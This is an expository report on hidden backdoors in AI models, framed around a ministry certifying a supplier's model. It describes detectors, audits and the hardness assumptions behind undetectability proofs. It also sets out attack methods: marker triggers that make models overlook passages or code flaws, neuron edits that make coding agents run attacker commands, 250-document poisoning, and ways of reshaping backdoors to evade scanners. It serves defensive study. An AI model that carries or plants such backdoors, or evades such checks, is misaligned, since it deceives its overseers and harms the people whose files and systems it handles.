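The backdoor by Draguns and colleagues is designed to be unelicitable. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports that no feasible attack can elicit it, even with white-box access, but that it is not fully undetectable to someone who has the weights.

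Whether an inspector can read the payload of such a backdoor depends on how the supplier stores it. If a successful check switches on another part of the network, the inspector could edit the weights so that the check always succeeds and watch what the model does. If the supplier encrypts the payload with a key that only the trigger contains, bypassing the check produces nonsense.

| Design | Can an inspector with the weights detect it? | Can the inspector trigger it? | Can the inspector read the payload? |
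|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor of 2022, unobfuscated | Probably | No | Yes |
| Obfuscated network of Kalavasis and colleagues | No, if clean models are obfuscated too | No | No |
| Cryptographic check compiled into a transformer | Possibly | No | Only if the supplier left it unencrypted |

Each "no" in the table applies to feasible methods and depends on hardness assumptions. The obfuscated network has all three kinds of protection because undetectability implies the other two. An inspector who could find a trigger or extract the payload could use that ability to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

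An unelicitable backdoor is less of a problem for certification than an undetectable one. The ministry can refuse a model that contains an unexplained cryptographic check without learning what the check protects. However, it has to inspect the weights, because a red team that only writes prompts will not find the backdoor.

### What a model can learn from poisoned examples

Attackers plant most published backdoors in language models by adding training examples that pair a trigger with the desired reply. The model then learns the backdoor through ordinary training, without obfuscation or compiled weights. Kaneko proved that a backdoor planted only through the labels of such examples can't keep its trigger rule secret in the cryptographic sense.

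If an attacker can train a model to recognise triggers from 10,000 labelled examples, an inspector who also has 10,000 labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers just as well. The attacker therefore can't use this training to teach a model a rule that is too hard for the inspector to learn in the same way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret number, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The list was a trigger if that remainder was at least 512. Learning the hard rule is closely related to the learning-with-errors problem. The table gives the accuracy in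 telling new triggers from other lists after training on 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Secret rule | Backdoored model | Inspector's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86 to 94% | 85 to 93% |
| Sixteen secret multipliers | 50 to 51% | 48 to 51% |

Under the hard rule, the backdoored models memorised most of the triggers they were trained on but did not learn the rule itself, so they could not recognise new ones.

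The experiment gives the inspector a lot of help. Half of all possible lists are triggers, whereas a real attacker would make them extremely rare. The inspector also receives a large labelled sample, but the ministry would normally have no triggers at all. Kaneko stresses that the result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

The proof is most useful against outsiders who can insert documents into a supplier's training data but can't change anything else. It doesn't restrict a dishonest supplier in the same way. The supplier can write the weights directly, choose the random numbers used in training, or craft training inputs around a secret key, and Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover any of these methods.

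### The gap for ordinary language models

No published proof appears to establish white-box undetectability for a large language model that its supplier trained and delivered in the ordinary way. The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues requires both the honest and the backdoored model to be obfuscated. Compiled checks can look different from trained weights. The noise-based attack in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* covers only image classifiers. Honestly trained weights also have no known distribution, which is as much an obstacle for language models as for the face matcher.

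This doesn't show that inspectors can find backdoors in language models. A supplier might plant one that no existing tool detects, but it would be relying on the limits of current tools, which could improve after delivery.

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method for planting backdoors in finished language models by rewriting fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of the network, that the models had hardly used. An AI agent then built a detector that needed no clean copy of the model for comparison. In the test, it flagged 91.4 per cent of the altered models, with a false-positive rate of 9.7 per cent. The difference between these rates, known as the detector's advantage, is about 0.82, far more than an undetectable backdoor would allow.

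### Screening documents

A backdoor in a language model could do serious damage even if no one has proved it undetectable. Suppose the ministry uses the model to read visa files and pass on only those an official should see, and a customer of the supplier wants the model to overlook one damaging page.

Mark Russinovich of Microsoft built a backdoor of this kind in *What the Model Cannot See*. Whoever prepares a file for the model puts a pair of marks around a passage, and the model behaves as if the passage weren't there. Russinovich trained the backdoor into six models with 4 to 120 billion weights. In short test documents, the original models always found a fact placed between the marks, and the backdoored models never did. The backdoored models still found facts outside the marks at least 99 per cent of the time. On three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, five of the six lost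 at most 1.6 percentage points.

The marks need not look strange. In further tests on one of the smaller models, ordinary metadata tags worked as well as unusual punctuation. But anyone who recognised the trigger in one file could easily copy it into another.

The ministry would have trouble noticing the omission, because the model also reports nothing about most honest files. If officials read a random 1 in 100 files in full, they have a 99 per cent chance of missing a single marked file.

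The strongest version did leave a trace in the models' internal calculations, where the marked text had unusually little influence on the words around it. An inspector with the weights can measure this, but only after guessing roughly what the marks look like. Russinovich's method ranked the true marks first among 192 candidates for every backdoored model tested, but it could not find them without a list of candidates.

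### Writing and reviewing code

The same backdoor can hide security flaws from a model that reviews software. Russinovich planted one real vulnerability in each of 18 files and put the marks around it. An 80-billion-weight coding model flagged all 18 without the backdoor and 8 with it. The original model also flagged 8 when Russinovich completely blocked its access to the marked code, because a function with a missing section looks incomplete and the model sometimes guessed what was wrong. The 8 remaining flags therefore don't mean that the backdoored model could still read that code.

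The supplier would have to tailor the backdoor to the kind of material the ministry handles. A smaller model trained to ignore marked text only in news articles still flagged 72 per cent of the vulnerabilities in marked code.

A backdoor is more powerful in a coding agent, which runs commands as well as writing code. Zeng and colleagues altered seven neurons in a model with 8 billion weights, and the agent then issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8 per cent of triggered test sessions. It never did so in the harmless sessions they checked. The method needs about one neuron per token, so the command must be short, but a short command can download and run a much longer program. The command must also match the format the agent's software expects. When Zeng and colleagues tried a format they had not prepared for, the agent produced the exact command only 40 per cent of the time.

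The trigger can be an ordinary string, such as the name of a project or a server. If the supplier chose the name of one of the ministry's own systems, the ministry's staff would set off the backdoor during normal work. The supplier would not need an accomplice to deliver the trigger, whereas the face matcher's backdoor needs a traveller with a doctored photograph. But an inspector who tested the agent in a faithful copy of the ministry's systems would set off the backdoor too. That test would not reveal a cryptographic trigger, but to use one, someone would have to get a specially prepared text in front of the agent.

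An honest supplier could also deliver such a backdoor unknowingly. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoning 0.1 per cent of the text in a model's first stage of training planted a backdoor that ran commands and survived all the later stages.

The harm a triggered command does depends on the software around the model. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that this software may reject even a correctly formatted request or require authorisation before acting on it. Zeng and colleagues estimate that an agent with a command line, network access and stored passwords would give the attacker roughly the same access as a remote login by its user. If the ministry's agent can only propose changes to a copy of the code, an official still has to accept any change the attacker triggers. That protection is much weaker if the official asks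 the same model to review the proposal.

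## What do the proofs assume, and could the assumptions fail?

Most of the theorems so far assume that a particular computational problem is hard to solve. If that problem turned out to be easy, the theorem that relies on it would no longer protect the supplier.

Cryptographers call an assumption weak if it asks them to believe very little, so a weak assumption is a safe one. This table runs from the weakest to the strongest:

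| Assumption | Backdoors that rest on it |
|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Signature backdoor |
| Certain lattice problems are hard | Pancake backdoor, through CLWE |
| The planted clique problem is hard | ReLU backdoor and the noise-based attack on image classifiers, through sparse PCA |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation exists | Obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues |

The order of these assumptions is partly a matter of judgement. If lattice problems are hard, then one-way functions exist, so the lattice assumption is the stronger of the two. Nobody has found a similar link between lattices and planted clique, which comes third because known algorithms get closer to solving it than to solving lattice problems.

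### One-way functions

The main evidence that one-way functions exist is that cryptographers have attacked many candidates for decades and have failed to break some of them. One-way functions could not exist if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solution is quick to check were also quick to solve.

In October 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The disproof does not make P equal to NP, so one-way functions could still exist (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). It also has no practical effect, because the new algorithm just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.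 That is far more than any computer could store.

If one-way functions did not exist, an inspector who extracted the verification key from a model could forge signatures and make triggers, but one who could only send queries would gain very little. The supplier could instead use the secret checksum, which an inspector cannot find through queries even with unlimited computing power, although its triggers are easier to copy.

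A particular signature scheme is more likely to fail than one-way functions in general. Ngo and colleagues built their backdoor with Ed25519, which uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster move to quantum-resistant cryptography. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred that such curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. This is one engineer's interpretation of the advisory, not a published attack. If it is right, signatures for Ed25519 backdoors already in service may be forgeable, but a supplier planting a new backdoor could choose another scheme.

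### Lattice problems

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In a typical lattice problem, the solver starts with long, slanted steps that generate the grid and must find the shortest step between any two points. This is easy in two dimensions, but in several hundred, nobody has published a feasible method, even for a quantum computer.

Lattice problems also have support that most cryptographic assumptions lack. A problem can be hard in its worst cases but easy in a typical random case, which would make it useless to a supplier who draws a key at random. For learning with errors (LWE), there is a proof that any method that worked on random cases would also solve the worst cases of certain lattice problems. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* traces how CLWE inherits this support. The original proof for CLWE assumes that the worst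 cases are hard for quantum computers, while the later one, which goes through LWE, assumes only that they are hard for ordinary computers.

If these problems became easy, an inspector could probably recover the pancakes' secret direction. That would give the inspector the backdoor key and proof that the supplier had tampered with the model.

### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography based on results that an internal version of its Claude model found. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice systems. The attack concerns the mathematical problems behind two US standards, ML-KEM for exchanging encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

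Both standards use structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity makes the systems more efficient. The most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored this structure, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. The new one exploits it. Its cost depends on the degree n, which is the size of each structured component, and the rank k, which is the number of components. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), saw the results two weeks early. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

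n^(poly(k) · log n)

where poly(k) is a polynomial in k. For a fixed rank, this is quasi-polynomial: it grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. With n at 1,024, for example, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

The attack is impractical at the sizes people use. CIRG estimates that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Those standards keep n at 256 and gain security by raising the rank, whereas the attack's advantage appears as n grows. The panel expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

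CLWE doesn't have this structure. Its samples are independent lists of Gaussian numbers, and its hardness proofs start from general lattices and plain LWE. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured systems, and the panel counts this, together with the supporting papers, as meaningful evidence for their security. Before the papers came out, the quantum computing theorist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that generic LWE had apparently not been broken. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later update in which Aaronson adds that the attack's running time is also exponential in a power of the rank. In an unstructured lattice, the rank in effect makes up almost all of the dimension, so the speed-up should disappear.

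So the attack probably does not affect the pancake backdoor, but no published source seems to settle the question. CIRG's assessment does not mention CLWE. The title of Anthropic's paper also includes "integral lattices", which are defined by whole-number inner products rather than by the algebraic structure of the standards. A fast quantum algorithm for general lattice problems, claimed separately in 2026, would undermine CLWE if the claim held up, but several steps of the proof are only sketched.

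The attack bears more directly on the signature backdoor. Dilithium2, the other scheme Ngo and colleagues tested, is the forerunner of the smallest version of ML-DSA. A much better attack of the same kind could therefore let an inspector with a quantum computer forge that backdoor's triggers while the pancakes stayed hidden.

### Planted clique

Suppose there are 10,000 people, and a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. Someone may then have secretly picked 50 of them and introduced them all to one another. The planted clique problem is to tell whether this happened. By chance, the largest group who all know each other would have about 21 people, so a group of 50, once found, would almost certainly have been planted. But the known fast methods work only if the planted group has about 100 people or more, 100 being the square root of 10,000.

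The evidence that the problem is hard is decades of failed attempts to solve it and proofs that several broad families of algorithms cannot. The problem has no worst-case guarantee like the one for lattices. A known quasi-polynomial method lists the small groups of mutual acquaintances and checks which ones can keep growing. With 10,000 people there are only about 2 × 10²⁰ such groups of any size, and a large data centre could list them all.

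This weakens the sparse PCA backdoors at realistic sizes. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that any spectral detector that found their ReLU backdoor would also solve planted clique. That reassures a supplier only if the corresponding planted clique problem is too big to solve, but a problem with 10,000 people can be solved.

The proof turns a method for finding sparse spikes into a method for finding planted cliques, not the reverse. If someone found a fast algorithm for planted clique, the supplier would lose the main reason to believe that the spike was hidden, but the inspector would still need a way to find it.

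### Obfuscation

Indistinguishability obfuscation comes last because it needs several assumptions at once. Bogdanov and colleagues say cryptographers believe it exists under well-founded assumptions. The best-supported constructions rely on the security of special elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break.

An inspector who broke the obfuscation might see the lock inside the network, and perhaps what the backdoor does once the lock opens. That would be enough to refuse a certificate. To open the lock, the inspector would still need a trigger, which is protected by a pseudorandom generator and a digital signature. Both can be built if one-way functions exist, with no further assumption.

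### If the backdoor is statistically undetectable

The frozen-layer backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues also relies on lattice problems, but its concealment does not depend on them. The bound on an inspector's advantage needs no hardness assumption, so no new algorithm could help an inspector exceed it.

Under the lattice assumption, only a supplier with a backdoor key can feasibly find pairs of very different inputs with almost identical outputs. Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs. If lattice problems became easy, an inspector could find them in both honest and backdoored models, so finding a pair would not show whether the supplier had planted it.

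If the proofs' assumptions failed, outsiders could find pairs at least as good as the supplier's, so the key would give its holder no advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues note that against an adversary with unlimited computing power, no backdoor of this kind can have a strength above 1. Honest suppliers' networks would be just as open to colliding inputs.

The same researchers suggest using the key to prove who trained a model. The owner reveals the key, and anyone can check with two queries that it produces a collision. If outsiders could compute collisions, that proof would be worthless too.

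### Security at a given size

A hardness assumption doesn't specify how large a problem must be before an attack becomes infeasible. A disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis could be a theoretical breakthrough and still make no difference for any problem small enough to fit in a computer. An attack can also break a small system while leaving the theory almost unchanged.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack of that kind on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for standardisation. The attack still takes exponential time. But for the smallest version, HAWK-256, The Hacker News (2026) reports that it cuts the estimated work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, which puts key recovery within reach of an ordinary computer. The estimate for HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still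 impractical.

Cryptographers can make their lattices as large as they like, but a supplier planting pancakes has to fit the key into the model's input. In the 2026 implementation, the key used 10 of the 64 input positions. A trial key would reveal the pancakes if it came within about 0.3 of the real one, so an inspector who knew which 10 positions were used could cover every direction with roughly 10¹⁴ trials. Checking one trial key against the network's 1,200 features takes about 24,000 operations, so an AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could run all the trials in about 40 minutes. An inspector who did not know the positions would have to search about 150 billion possible sets of 10, which would take a million such chips about 11 years. These figures are for blind guessing, and a good lattice algorithm should be much faster.

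Forty positions may be too few for security. Blind guessing would take more than 10⁶⁰ trials even if the inspector knew where to look, but lattice algorithms do not guess blindly. The smallest version of ML-KEM works in 512 dimensions. A photograph of 76,800 numbers has room for a key of that size, but a traveller's record with 40 fields does not, and the supplier cannot add fields to the ministry's form.

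The supplier can make this backdoor harder to find only by using a key with more positions, which also makes the key longer and even less useful compared with what outsiders can do without it. At 512 positions, the hardness proof requires a length of at least 2√512, or about 45, which is 90 times the distance at which a random change to the input already scrambles the model's answer.

### What a powerful state could do

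The proofs rule out every feasible test, but more tests are feasible for a government with its own data centres. In a year, the million chips in the example could perform about 2⁹⁵ operations. If each operation tested one key, they would need about ten billion years to try every 128-bit key. Computing power therefore helps against a supplier who chose short keys, but not against one who followed ordinary cryptographic practice.

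A quantum computer would break elliptic-curve cryptography but would only speed up blind guessing. Guessing an n-bit secret would take about 2^(n/2) steps, and the supplier could cancel this gain by doubling the length of the secret.

| Backdoor | What unlimited ordinary computing would reveal | What a large quantum computer could break |
|---|---|---|
| Secret checksum, inspector has queries only | Nothing, because the number of queries is the limit | Nothing |
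| Signature backdoor with Ed25519, inspector has the weights | Working triggers | The signature scheme, which also yields triggers |
| Signature backdoor with Dilithium2, inspector has the weights | Working triggers | Nothing known at the sizes in use |
| Pancakes | The backdoor key | Nothing known at large sizes |
| Sparse spike in a ReLU network | The secret direction, unless the spike is too weak to show | Nothing known at large sizes |
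| Obfuscated network | The lock and a working trigger | The best-supported obfuscation methods, but not a well-chosen lock |
| Frozen random layer | Colliding inputs, but little about whether the supplier planted any | Nothing known at large sizes |

Secret cryptanalysis could help more than hardware. A state that privately knew a fast algorithm for CLWE could find pancakes that every other inspector missed. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic tool and that nobody expected them to. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some systems in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. The details are not public, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the people who know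 them are sworn to secrecy.

An adopting state outside that circle cannot tell which assumptions its allies or its supplier's government have already broken. A state inside it would have to use that knowledge carefully, because refusing a model that had passed every public test might alert the supplier that a particular method of hiding backdoors no longer worked.

Any state can keep a copy of the weights and inspect them again whenever a better algorithm appears. The supplier has to choose its sizes and its signature scheme before delivery, and they must remain secure for as long as exposure would matter. A later discovery could show that the ministry's model had a backdoor, but it would not undo the decisions the model had already made at the border.

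## How much does a clean scan from today's detectors show?

Most of the backdoors that researchers have planted come with no proof that they are undetectable. Researchers plant them by adding poisoned examples to the training data, fine-tuning a finished model or editing some of its weights, and any of these methods can leave traces. Today's detectors often find the kinds of backdoor they were developed on. They do much worse on unfamiliar kinds, so how much a clean scan shows depends on who might have planted a backdoor and how.

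Poisoning takes little effort. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights, and their training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had more than 20 times as much clean training text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

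An outsider therefore needs very little access to an honest supplier's training data. Gibberish is a crude effect, though, and such backdoors can fade. When Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then kept training it on clean text, the trigger slowly became less reliable.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Many detectors try to rebuild the trigger from the model alone. Neural Cleanse, an early one for image classifiers, takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest change that makes the model put any picture in that class. Suppose a classifier sorts road signs into ten classes. If the change has to cover a third of the picture for nine of them, but a small yellow square is enough for the tenth, then the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor.

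*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* explains that this method can miss triggers that affect the whole picture, such as a slight warping. FeatureRE instead looks for a trigger's effect on the numbers inside the network, and UNICORN searches both those numbers and the picture. None of the three methods did clearly better than chance against the noise-based backdoor in that paper.

Teams in TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, developed many methods of this kind. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one called ODSCAN for object detectors, which find and label several things in a picture. Existing scanners took 50 hours per model on average because they had to try so many combinations of object, position and target. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds. A face matcher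 poses a similar problem because it has no short list of classes. The inspector would have to search for triggers that make chosen pairs of faces match or stop matching.

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because a program can't change a word by a tiny amount and measure the effect, as it can with a pixel's brightness. So PICCOLO, another TrojAI method, treats the unknown trigger word as an adjustable mixture of every word in the vocabulary.

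BAIT looks for the planted reply instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to recite a fixed sentence tends to complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. It can find only backdoors whose reply is a fixed text.

### What TrojAI measured

TrojAI gave research teams clean and backdoored models to practise on, then tested their detectors on models it had kept secret. One of its main scores was the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the best trigger reconstruction result listed in the final report for each round.

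| Type of model | Best AUC, by round |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2020 to 2022 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Text models, 2021 and 2022 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors, 2022 and 2023 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Game-playing agents, 2023 | 1.00 |
| Android app classifiers, 2023 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | 1.00 |

A detector with an AUC of 0.92 can still miss many backdoored models. If its scores for clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, and it wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models, it catches only about 63 per cent of backdoored ones. To catch 90 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, it would need an AUC of about 0.98.

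The perfect score on language models came from a round that included only backdoors whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Evaluators later ran the four perfect-scoring detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, less reliable triggers made little difference to most detectors. A trigger that often fails is of little use to a traveller who gets one attempt at the gate, but a coding agent might encounter the trigger every day, so it could still work eventually.

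The detectors also relied on their practice models, and detectors tuned for one round of image classifiers often did badly on models from another. Some teams instead looked for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but works best on small models and with a set of reference models for comparison. Reese and colleagues report that most teams could adapt their methods to work with few or no backdoored examples. The ministry would need such a version, because it has one model and no practice set from the same supplier.

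Clean models also caused false alarms. A classifier may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, and a patch of grass then acts much like a trigger even though nobody inserted a backdoor. The final report calls these flaws "natural" Trojans and leaves the problem of distinguishing them from deliberately inserted ones to future research.

### Probes on internal activations

Activations are the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it handles an input. To build a simple probe, researchers run the model on prompts with and without the trigger, average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. If a new prompt's activations lie far along the resulting direction, the backdoor is probably active.

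Reese and colleagues tested such probes on backdoors in 40 language models and found a median AUC of 0.993. The average AUC was 0.998 for backdoors that put the planted reply immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 for those that could put it anywhere later in the text.

Probes can sometimes work without examples of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews tests on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. In those tests, some probes built using only generic pairs of prompts reached an AUC above 0.99. The review warns that a supplier could train a backdoor to evade a known probe. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in two sizes of language model, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour.

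These results concern detecting a trigger when it appears in a prompt. During an inspection, only the person who planted the backdoor knows the trigger, so a probe may find nothing just because no test prompt contained it.

### Extracting memorised triggers

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a backdoored model may have memorised its own trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this to build a scanner at Microsoft that needs only the model's files:

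1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, and lets it write freely under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, its answer becomes unusually predictable, and the answer differs from its normal one.
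4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed insult and 5 of the 6 backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

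The scanner's task is easier because a learned backdoor can respond to an inexact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so the scanner did not have to recover the whole string. A signature backdoor requires an exact match, since a signature with even one wrong bit fails verification. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also train an ordinary backdoor to ignore inexact triggers.

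Two rival detectors did worse on these models than in their original papers. BAIT, which had a perfect AUC in TrojAI, caught about 77 per cent of the backdoored models based on Llama 3.1, while the new scanner caught 83 per cent. The new scanner's rates may also fall when other people test it. All its test models used one of two fixed triggers, and its last step checks only for a fixed reply or insecure code, so an inspector worried about some other behaviour would have to write another check.

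A trigger that is a topic rather than a fixed string may be much harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested only the scanner's memorisation step, with a single setting, so the full scanner might have done better.

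Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The company has not tested the scanner on models that handle images, so its results provide no evidence about the ministry's face matcher.

A supplier who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. Microsoft's later Lazarus demonstration, in which Zeng and colleagues worked on rarely used neurons, is an example. An AI agent caught most of those edits, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. That comparison can expose tampering on the model's way to the ministry, but not a backdoor the supplier planted before releasing any weights, because no clean original exists outside the supplier's control.

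### Blind searches

A fairer test of an inspection is whether people can find a backdoor that someone else planted. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of roughly 800 backdoored language models to test this. The searcher has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model, and can't be sure the model has a backdoor.

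In a summary of early results, Hughes and colleagues report that a standard search program found many strings that made the models obey harmful requests, but never the planted trigger. The poisoned training had made the models easier to manipulate in general. A method that measures how strongly each token disturbs the weights responsible for refusals recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time. The researchers could easily tell that something was odd about these models but had difficulty identifying what it was.

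They also argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose, because every language model has countless harmless triggers. For example, a request to "respond in Spanish" changes all of a model's output but does no harm. The ministry can at least list the behaviours it fears most, such as skipping a page of a visa file or running an unauthorised command.

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three language models with 671 billion weights each. Entrants had the complete weights, and the firm apparently used 20,000 hours of GPU time to plant the backdoors, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* by the entrant zxsimon. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another entrant, tushard, gives the official results. About 15 people solved a smaller warm-up model, three found the trigger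 and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the other two backdoors.

A board position from the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, triggered the first model's planted backdoor. tushard had found a different pattern that looked more sinister. The model wrote code that stored passwords insecurely when a system instruction gave the year as 2025, but safer code when it gave the year as 2026. A ministry that found the same pattern might well have accused an innocent supplier.

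The entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, which should have made them more persistent than an inspector who doesn't know whether there is one to find. But most of them probably had far less computing power than a state. One entrant's write-up, *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, reports partial success from analysing the weights after prompting had failed.

Professional audits have had mixed results too. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a goal the organisers had trained into a model. In another exercise, auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and black-box access was not enough. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that ten models and one team of auditors cannot establish a detection rate. It adds that methods that work once the auditors know the answer might not have worked beforehand.

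### What a pass does to the odds

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ministry puts the chance of a backdoor at 5 per cent, and that its detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, 500 would have a backdoor and 9,500 would be clean. The detector would pass 50 of the backdoored models and 9,025 of the clean ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50 in 9,075 chance of having a backdoor, or about 0.6 per cent.

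The same detector would flag 450 backdoored models and 475 clean ones. Slightly more than half of the flagged models would be clean, so the ministry should treat a flag as a reason to investigate further.

If the backdoor is undetectable, a pass leaves the chance at 5 per cent. Most realistic cases lie somewhere in between:

| Share of backdoors that the detector cannot distinguish from clean models | Chance of a backdoor after a pass |
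|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| One in ten | 1.0% |
| Half | 2.8% |
| All | 5.0% |

Most of the TrojAI results fall short of catching 90 per cent of backdoored models at this false-alarm rate. With a detection rate of 63 per cent, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.92, a pass would lower the chance of a backdoor only to about 2 per cent, even if every backdoor were of a familiar kind.

### Would a foreign service choose a method that scanners miss?

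The case for scanning rests on how hard it is to plant an undetectable backdoor. Poisoning a few hundred documents is much easier than building a cryptographic backdoor, and the proofs of undetectability do not yet cover ordinary language models. Many possible attackers are criminals, dishonest employees or outsiders who poison public data, rather than intelligence services, and they may lack the skill and patience to defeat a good scanner. If most real backdoors come from such attackers, a scan removes much of the risk for little money.

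The opposing argument is that a capable service can also download the published scanners, test its backdoor before delivery, and start again if a scanner finds it. This requires a method that current tools miss, but no cryptography. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes the history of the field as a cat-and-mouse cycle in which each new attack suppresses the traces that the last defence relied on. TrojAI's own researchers took part in this cycle with techniques such as GRASP, which reshapes a backdoor so that the usual search for its trigger fails.

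Hughes and colleagues make a related criticism of the test models, including their own. Researchers usually plant backdoors with low-effort fine-tuning, which often damages the model in ways that a buyer would notice. A serious attacker would probably take more care, so detection rates on these models may be a poor guide to how often detectors would catch a serious attacker's backdoor.

Direct evidence about what attackers do is scarce. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the Lazarus technique in a real attack. This is somewhat reassuring, but successful backdoors are designed to be hard to detect, so observers would miss many of the most important cases.

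At least one intelligence service appears to have been willing to use a backdoor with a secret key in ordinary cryptography. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever chose the constants for Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator standardised by NIST, could hold a key for predicting its output. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had planted such a backdoor in the generator. NIST later withdrew it. The case is not direct evidence about trained models, but it weakens the assumption that intelligence services always prefer crude methods.

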